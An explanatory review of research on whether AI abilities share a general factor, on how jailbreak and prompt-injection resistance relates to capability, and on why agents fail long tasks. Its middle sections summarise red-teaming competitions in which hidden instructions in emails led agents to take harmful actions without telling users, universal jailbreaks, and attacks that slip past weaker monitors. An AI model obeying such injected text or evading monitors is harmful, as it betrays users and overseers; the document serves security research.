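Burnham's second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to simulated office work, operating a computer and a factory-building game, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that ranked highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". This is direct but weak evidence from benchmark data that skill at long tasks can vary separately from skill at hard reasoning.

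### Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes unrelated work to improve. Customers want all of them, so developers work on them all. The deep world corresponds to the shared-cause hypothesis and the contingent world to separate work.

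Benchmark scores look almost the same whether one shared improvement raises them all or separate teams each raise their own. If a laboratory's mathematics, programming and agent teams each make some progress before every release, the first principal component of the scores will be large even though no team's work helped another's. The difference would appear only in the smaller components, where models from a laboratory that neglected one team should lag on that team's tests.

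Burnham's interpretation of Claudiness is that Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and without additional investment its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham calls this weak evidence for the contingent world and thinks that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. That spending is not conclusive either, because training on specialised data might turn out to generalise widely.

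If the world is contingent, developers with enough money and data can still keep raising every score, but they have to pay for each gain. A forecaster who extrapolates the general dimension is then extrapolating developers' spending, and could be badly wrong about any ability they stop paying for.

Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data, to see whether the scores still follow the general dimension. But outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, and benchmarks tend to attract attention when top models do badly on them. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, came fairly close to such a test by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined scores of ten models correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as expected in a deep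 world. Scores on one part, in which the model completes a pattern of pictures, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With so few models, neither figure is precise, and the picture puzzles also depend on the ability to interpret images, which several of the models did poorly.

### Why studies find different numbers of dimensions

In other analyses, a few dimensions account for most of the variation in scores, but the number differs between analyses. Haznitrama and colleagues, who also tested ten models themselves, found one factor in published scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found two dimensions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, and Kearns (2025) used five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

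| Study | Models and tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variation |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 leading models, 133 benchmarks, 23% of the possible scores | Two dimensions with over 90% of the variation on shared benchmarks |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Three factors with 82%: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning |
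| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models, 8 benchmarks | Three components with about 97%, nearly 80% of it in the first |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 parts of one benchmark | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variation |

Some of the disagreement is only about how many factors to interpret. Ruan and colleagues found a first component about as dominant as the single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found, but also interpreted the small components after it, which emphasise reasoning and programming. The three factors in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could underlie them. That study had barely more models than tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

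A study's results also depend on its choice of tests, because it cannot detect an ability that none of them measures. The 2023 study found a language-modelling factor because its tasks included predicting the next word of ordinary text, which most benchmark collections omit. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method of rating tasks by the abilities they require, objects that Burnham's analysis relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

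The choice of models also affects which factors appear. As the ADeLe Team points out, factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ. If every model in a sample can follow a plan, or none can, planning explains none of the variation and does not appear as a factor, however important it is. Because models change quickly, the factors may change too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to establish a second factor.

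Adding people to the sample changes the result again. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly and do no better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale can't represent both patterns, so a 2026 extension of Epoch's index that includes human scores uses four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question sets. Agent tasks and scientific reasoning fall on separate axes, as we would expect if planning were a distinct ability. But only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the analysis produced these axes only with added assumptions about how people rank and how each model family improves over time.

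The scale researchers use for scores can change how many factors they find. Kearns argues that the general factor is a proxy for model size. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When the analysis included model size and treated scores as an S-shaped function of ability, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without including size, they accounted for 41% and 37%, so the change of curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the general factor. In the analysis with both changes, a third factor accounted for 14%. It covered tasks such as tracking objects as people swap them, which a long plan also requires, and appeared mainly in the largest models.

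The ADeLe Team avoids the problem by defining 18 abilities in advance. This gives a more detailed profile of each model, but the researchers chose the number 18, so it isn't evidence of how many abilities a developer has to work on separately.

### Release dates, model size and money

Newer models do better on most tests, so scores collected over several years will correlate highly whatever the reason for the progress. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 72% on the hardest GPQA questions. Two tests with nothing in common except those trends would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or about 0.58.

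Removing the trend weakens the general dimension but does not eliminate it. In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In *One Capability or Many* (2026), a similar adjustment reduced the largest factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters instead, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

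Training compute is harder to adjust for because many developers do not publish it. *One Capability or Many* had compute figures for 58 models. For these models, adjusting for date alone lowered the largest factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The paper suggests that the two measures overlap because later models are also larger, so the result is weak evidence of how much compute matters apart from date.

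Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, where a developer trains several sizes in much the same way, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9 in each family. More compute therefore improves many abilities at once, without a separate project for each, which counts against the purest version of the contingent world. This result does not show that there is one underlying ability, because the training data contains mathematics, code and stories, and a larger model may learn more from each.

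The correlation that remains after these adjustments may still reflect the larger budgets of some developers. No public record breaks down spending by capability, so researchers cannot adjust for budgets as they can for release dates.

Selecting different models can reverse a correlation. In the invented table, mathematics and agent tasks correlate at 0.8 across all the models, but they rank B and C in opposite orders, and also D and E. *BenchScope* (2026) found a reversal in real data. Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, correlate at about +0.5 across a public leaderboard of 4,576 models, but at −0.635 in a selected group of 188 of them. Adjusting for model size within the group hardly changed the negative correlation, so how the group was chosen probably matters more than model size.

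Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its time-horizon scores cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order. A benchmark that covers only models from the past year could more easily rank them differently from other tests. The general dimension is therefore less informative for choosing between two current models than the headline correlations suggest.

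A negative correlation also may not show a trade-off. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a trade-off that the general factor had hidden. But removing a component that weights all five tests almost equally forces each model's leftover scores to add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the leftover scores vary equally across tests, their average correlation has to be −0.25. Removing the component would therefore produce an average near −0.24 even without a trade-off, although the pattern of individual pairs may still mean something. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive.

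The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found a more plausible trade-off. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict ordinary text worse (−0.50). Few developers would mind the worse prediction, since the purpose of these models is no longer to continue text.

### The same argument about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about this inference for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. According to Krakauer, a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. That is a smaller share than in most tables of AI scores. g is well established as a statistical summary, but psychologists still dispute whether it corresponds to anything in the brain that causes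 the scores.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Several cheap thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings. An economic index also summarises figures that move together, but it causes none of them. Factor analysis can produce a general factor in both cases. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes a blunter version of the point from van Bork and colleagues: any data set in which all the tests correlate positively will support a general-factor model, whether or not a general factor exists.

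A rival explanation for why scores rise together is that the tests overlap. Under the sampling theory that Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, each test draws on many small mental processes, and any two tests share some of them. AI benchmarks overlap in this way, since nearly all of them require a model to read instructions and keep to an answer format. Critics reply that some narrow tests correlate strongly with g, the general factor in human test scores, and that brain damage sometimes impairs a single ability where the theory would predict broader harm.

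Another explanation is that abilities help each other to grow. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare the mind to a lake. Clean water, plants and fish support one another, so a lake that scores well on one measure tends to score well on the rest, although nothing in it corresponds to a general quality of lakes. Their model of this "mutualism" describes the growth of each ability x as

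dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other abilities. Left to itself, ability i would grow at a rate set by aᵢ until it reached its own limit, Kᵢ. The second term adds the help it gets from the others, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help from ability j.

Two abilities are enough to show the effect. If each helps the other with strength c, growth stops when

x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

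In the solution to these equations, x₁ is proportional to K₁ + c·K₂, and x₂ to K₂ + c·K₁. If the limits K₁ and K₂ vary equally from person to person and are unrelated, the finished abilities have a correlation of 2c/(1 + c²), which is 0.69 when c is 0.4. A correlation nearly as large as Epoch's can therefore arise without any common cause.

If every ability helps every other to grow equally, mutualism predicts the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor that affects all tests equally. No amount of data on fully developed abilities could then distinguish the two explanations, so psychologists have had to measure people repeatedly as they develop. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) followed people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in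 reasoning, and that better reasoners made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general-factor model. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight.

Mutualism in AI would mean that each ability helps the other develop. Better reasoning might help a model learn to plan, and practice at planning might give it more occasions to reason. Researchers can't confirm this by comparing the scores of finished models, but they can look for it by measuring one model at several points in its training, or by training it on one ability and testing the other. They can also repeat the training with a single change, an advantage psychologists don't have.

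The analogy with people has limits. Krakauer points out that AI models are a series of deliberate improvements on one another, trained on overlapping text by companies that know which benchmarks customers will look at. These factors raise the correlations between test scores, and they have no counterpart in Spearman's data on people.

### Attack resistance is largely missing

These studies cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and, in some cases, agent tasks. Neither the benchmarks with large weights in Burnham's two components nor the eight that Ruan and colleagues used measure resistance to attack. Epoch AI publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, but a model that is good at breaking into computer systems may still be easy to jailbreak. The general capability found in these studies therefore covers at most reasoning and long-horizon planning, not resistance to attack.

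Adding a few attack tests to an index would reveal little about whether capable models are harder to attack. If every test counted equally, two attack tests added to Epoch's 41 benchmarks would account for less than 5% of the total variation, so the first component could stay dominant even if resistance to attack were unrelated to it. If almost every model failed under a strong attack, their scores would hardly differ, and factor analysis would not reveal the weakness. Researchers have to compare attack results with general capability directly.

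## Whether more capable models resist attack better

More capable models are slightly harder to attack on average, but the link is weak. The developer's defenses seem to matter more than how well the model reasons. The evidence comes mostly from public competitions, in which people win money for breaking models, and from expert testers who record how much time or money a successful attack takes.

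### Altered questions and jailbreaks

In an early comparison from 2024, Ren and colleagues compared the safety scores of 26 chat models with their general capability, based on 12 ordinary benchmarks. More capable models tended to score higher on robustness tests that slightly alter the text of ordinary questions, but this pattern did not hold for jailbreak tests.

The difference probably comes from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model has to judge whether a film review is favourable after some of its words have been swapped for near-synonyms. The score is based on right answers, so a model that reads better will do better on the altered reviews too. A jailbreak test is scored on refusals. Being better at chemistry doesn't by itself make a model refuse to help with a chemical weapon, and it makes the help more dangerous if the attacker succeeds.

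Another weakness of tests with a fixed set of attacks is that real attackers adapt. Zou argued in a 2025 talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that such tests create a false sense of security. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests by July 2026, so those tests could no longer distinguish a good defence from a better one. Competitions avoid this problem because participants keep inventing new attacks.

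### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. Participants do not know which model they are attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran for a month from March 2025. The agents had roles such as medical clerk or calendar assistant, each with written rules and simulated tools. Participants either talked to an agent directly or hid instructions in material it would read. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour participants targeted.

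*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers only attacks that use hidden instructions. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant writes part of one email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. This rule lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the conditions on its reply.

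| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Link between resistance and science scores | R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31 | Correlation of 0.31 (p = 0.3) |

In the later competition, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between these rates and the models' scores on GPQA's science questions, so models with better science scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates. With 13 models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time even if there were no link (p = 0.3).

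Zou and colleagues also found a weak link between attack resistance and GPQA scores, and little or no link with release date. The R² in the table comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and sponsored the 2025 competition. The report attributes the figure to the joint competition with Gray Swan, and UK AISI researcher Xander Davies showed the same comparison in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), so the paper, the report and the talk all describe one data set. The figure nearly matches the correlation from the later competition, which looks like a coincidence because the models and attacks were different.

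### How much so few models can show

A correlation from 13 models is very imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.29 to 0.74 for the correlation between resistance and science scores. The typical correlation between two ordinary benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, 0.73, falls just inside that range. The later competition's results alone therefore can't quite rule out that resistance to attack follows general capability as closely as mathematics or coding does. They also can't rule out a mild trade-off, in which more capable models are slightly less resistant.

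Combining the competitions makes the estimate somewhat more precise. If the earlier figure is based on the 19 models that Zou and colleagues retested after their competition, the pooled interval is about −0.06 to 0.61. That excludes a link as close as the typical one between benchmarks but is consistent with a moderate one. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same developer resemble one another and so aren't fully independent observations.

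One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also probably weakens the correlation, because it had a high science score, around 85%, but the highest attack success rate. That rate may partly reflect which attacks people happened to try. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% on Nova 1 Premier.

The capability scores may not quite match the models that participants attacked. To treat all models alike, the organisers switched reasoning off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the GPQA scores came from Epoch AI's separate tests. If Epoch tested a model with reasoning on, the score overstates the ability of a version that ran in the competition with reasoning off. It is hard to judge from these data how much reasoning itself affects resistance, because Kimi K2 was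 the only model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both with and without it.

Attackers' effort was also uneven. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could switch freely between models. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between how many people attacked a model and the success rate. But the best attackers may still have concentrated on particular models, which a count of people would not show.

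### Differences within and between model families

More capable models look more resistant when they are compared only with others from the same developer. In the later competition, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the least capable. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and more resistant than Nova 1 Premier. Models in a family share much of their training, so these comparisons remove some of the differences between companies. But there are few of them, and three models would land in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The Claude comparison was also uneven, because Haiku was the only Claude model with reasoning switched on.

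Other model families do not show the same pattern. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which is about ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, was not proportionally more robust. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but clearly different attack success rates. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's attack tests on coding.

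The differences between developers are larger. Kimi K2 had about the same science score as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 4.8% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 8.5% for Gemini. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, resisted attacks far better than either. A model can therefore be among the most resistant without being among the most capable, which counts against a one-way dependence of resistance on general capability. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe affect its resistance more than its capability does.

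A "recipe" covers everything a developer does, so this conclusion doesn't identify which part provides the protection. Work on defences doesn't guarantee robustness. The open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were generally less robust, and they included Meta's SecAlign 70B, which shares its name with a published method for training models to resist prompt injection.

The rerun attacks also suggest that models can be roughly ranked by resistance, and that this ranking corresponds only loosely to their ranking by general capability. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in 2025. If each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, attacks would transfer about equally well in both directions.

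### Expert effort and targeted investment

UK AISI measures resistance by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. They compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier model, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later model required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. By late 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

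The 40-fold figure compares only two models, which the report does not name. It also depends on what the testers already knew, because if the public attack had not existed, the earlier model would have taken longer to break and the ratio would have been smaller.

In the competition data, more capable models resisted attack a bit better, but Davies considers that trend much too small to explain a 40-fold change. He credits targeted investment by developers, such as extra robustness training and separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations.

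His best evidence comes from attacks on one model in different subjects. Testers needed about five hours to jailbreak it for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Since the model was the same, general capability cannot explain the thirtyfold difference. The developer had focused its defenses on biological requests. UK AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses may also be easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary users. It says this could explain part of the gap.

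This evidence does not rule out a role for capability. Developers often use AI models to monitor other models, so a better general model could also become a better monitor. But developers still have to build and train that monitor, which counts here as separate work even if general progress makes it easier.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker with an automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI's researchers attacked all four models with the same toolkit, sending several hundred thousand prompts in total.

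| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

The highest figure is at least 240 times the lowest. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It points out that every weakness it found belonged to a known type of attack, against which other developers already had defences in use. If so, the companies with weaker models could have closed the gap without making their models more capable in general.

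The ranking by itself is weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of the most capable models. Either investment or capability could explain the order, and four models are too few to separate the two. The prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, so a model that resisted the attacks in these tests may not resist others.

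### The model and the safeguards around it

Many of these tests measure more than the model. A commercial AI system may also include filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and monitors that look for signs of misuse. UK AISI and FAR.AI attacked these safeguards along with the model. A developer could therefore make an attack require many times more effort by adding a better filter, without changing the model.

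Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to switch such layers off, so their figures are closer to the models' own resistance. Gray Swan's chief executive told Fortune that participants on the company's public platform now attack models with their guardrails in place (Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Someone who compares break rates from these two settings may mistake a new filter for a more robust model.

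VentureBeat reports that in one test from Anthropic's February 2026 safety report, a single attack on a system without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, 200 of them would almost always have included a success, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

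A more capable model can also be easier to attack if its safeguards rely on a weaker monitor. UK AISI points out that an attacker may find a way to communicate that the model understands and the monitor does not. If a developer upgrades the model but keeps the old monitor, attackers may have more ways to do this.

In other comparisons, differences in safeguards could make capability and resistance look linked when they are not. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a safety index that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026. The index combines how often models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often they answer harmless ones. A chart compares the index with the models' intelligence scores. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety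 classifiers. This is realistic, because anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. But closed models are on average more capable, so the most capable models in the chart would tend to look safer even if intelligence had no effect on resistance.

### Results from late 2026

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026, participants attacked 24 models. They broke GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant, in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, in 11.4%. Gray Swan also estimates how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get help with chemical or biological weapons:

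| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The two OpenAI models fail at similar rates, while the Google model fails two to four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. In these results, as in the earlier competitions, failure rates are more alike among models from the same developer than between developers.

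The range in the November competition, from 0.3% to 11.4%, is similar to the 0.5% to 8.5% that Dziemian and colleagues found. Models could still have improved, because the scenarios and the attackers had also changed. Gray Swan's chief executive told Fortune that developers have made their models substantially more robust since the company's first competition in 2024, when skilled participants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. Attacks on agents now take more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to carry them out. Davies has seen attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defences improve. If attacks and defences improve at the same pace, the break rate stays flat even as the models improve.

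Changes in attackers can also distort results within a single competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, after participants had practised on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

A large number of successes may include many versions of the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may just repeat one attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies but kept near-copies. One participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The attack success rate against a model can therefore depend on whether someone happened to try a similar attack on it.

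Running the same attacks on old and new models avoids some of these problems. Of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The newer model is more capable, but Google may also have worked on its defences, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Old attacks also become less informative over time, because Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on its models. A later model may resist those attacks because its developer trained it on them.

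## Experiments that separate reasoning from planning

To find out whether agents fail long tasks because of bad planning or small reasoning mistakes, researchers have given models finished plans to follow, changed how agents choose each step, and lengthened puzzles without changing the rules.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

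n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the formula gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the length at 50% success is about 0.693 / (1 − p). An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long.

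Pessimists and optimists both use this formula. Pessimists point out that an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, basing each piece on the earlier ones.) Optimists point out that going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on an ordinary test, but would let the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

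Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that scores on short questions can seem to level off while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially. For the task length that a model completes with 50% success to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

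Real agents can correct mistakes. This formula leaves that out, and so implies that long-horizon planning depends on reasoning and needs little work of its own. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). At 99% accuracy, repairing nine errors in ten extends the length from 69 steps to about 693, the same gain as raising accuracy to 99.9%. Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case the formula is too optimistic.

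*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) makes a more general pessimistic argument. It proves that a model's tendency towards the right conclusion shrinks exponentially along an unbroken chain of steps, even when there are no choices to make. The proof assumes, without deriving it, that every step loses at least a fixed share of the information that separates the right track from the wrong one. It also excludes backtracking and outside feedback. The paper's practical conclusion, which is milder than that of LeCun's slide, is that long reasoning has to stop at intervals to consolidate what it has established.

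### Following a finished plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experimenters supply both the plan (the sequence of words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps.

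The first experiment tested models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. The models made almost no mistakes when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. The mistakes came when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

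Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To test whether the growing amount of text or the mistakes in it caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, but barely so for models with more than 200 billion parameters. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

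When models reasoned before each answer, their earlier mistakes no longer made later ones more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success rather than plausible continuation. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Deleting older turns also helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their previous total worked less well, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

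Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without a chain of thought, even very large models could not handle more than six. If errors were equally likely at every step, Gemini's result would correspond to an accuracy of 99.81% per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then produce an 18-fold difference in length. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures don't show what current AI can do.

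This is good evidence that a model can fail a long task without choosing a bad plan, and that more reasoning at each step can prevent the failure. But the experiment covers only part of long-horizon planning. Unlike the model in the experiment, an agent at work has many possible actions, may find several good plans, and can sometimes undo a mistake.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) interpreted failures on long puzzles differently. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of counters swap places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

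Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty but had no advantage on easy ones, and that both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which scores fell to near zero, reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned a general ability to solve planning problems.

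The number of pieces in a puzzle is a poor guide to how many moves it takes. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives formulas for the length of the shortest solutions. Going from 5 pieces to 10 raises that length from 31 moves to 1,023 in the Tower of Hanoi and from 35 to 120 in Checker Jumping (counting pieces of each colour), while in Blocks World it grows only in proportion to the number of blocks.

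Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the experiment's design. The longest Hanoi solutions risked exceeding the models' output limits, which their answers sometimes mentioned. The automatic grading did not distinguish answers that were cut short from reasoning failures. Some River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people.

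Shojaee and colleagues then removed these River Crossing puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They kept their main conclusion because models already failed on much smaller puzzles. An eight-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, well within the output limit, and the first wrong move usually came around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that output limits were not the main cause of failure on the Tower of Hanoi.

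Accumulated errors can explain only part of the Hanoi collapse. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if accuracy per move stayed the same, a model that solved 80% of seven-disc puzzles would solve about 64% of eight-disc ones, and one that solved 50% would solve about 25%. The Claude model Apple tested went from solving many seven-disc puzzles to almost no eight-disc ones, so it must have become less accurate on each move. It also made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 discs but before move 50 with 12, although the same procedure solves both.

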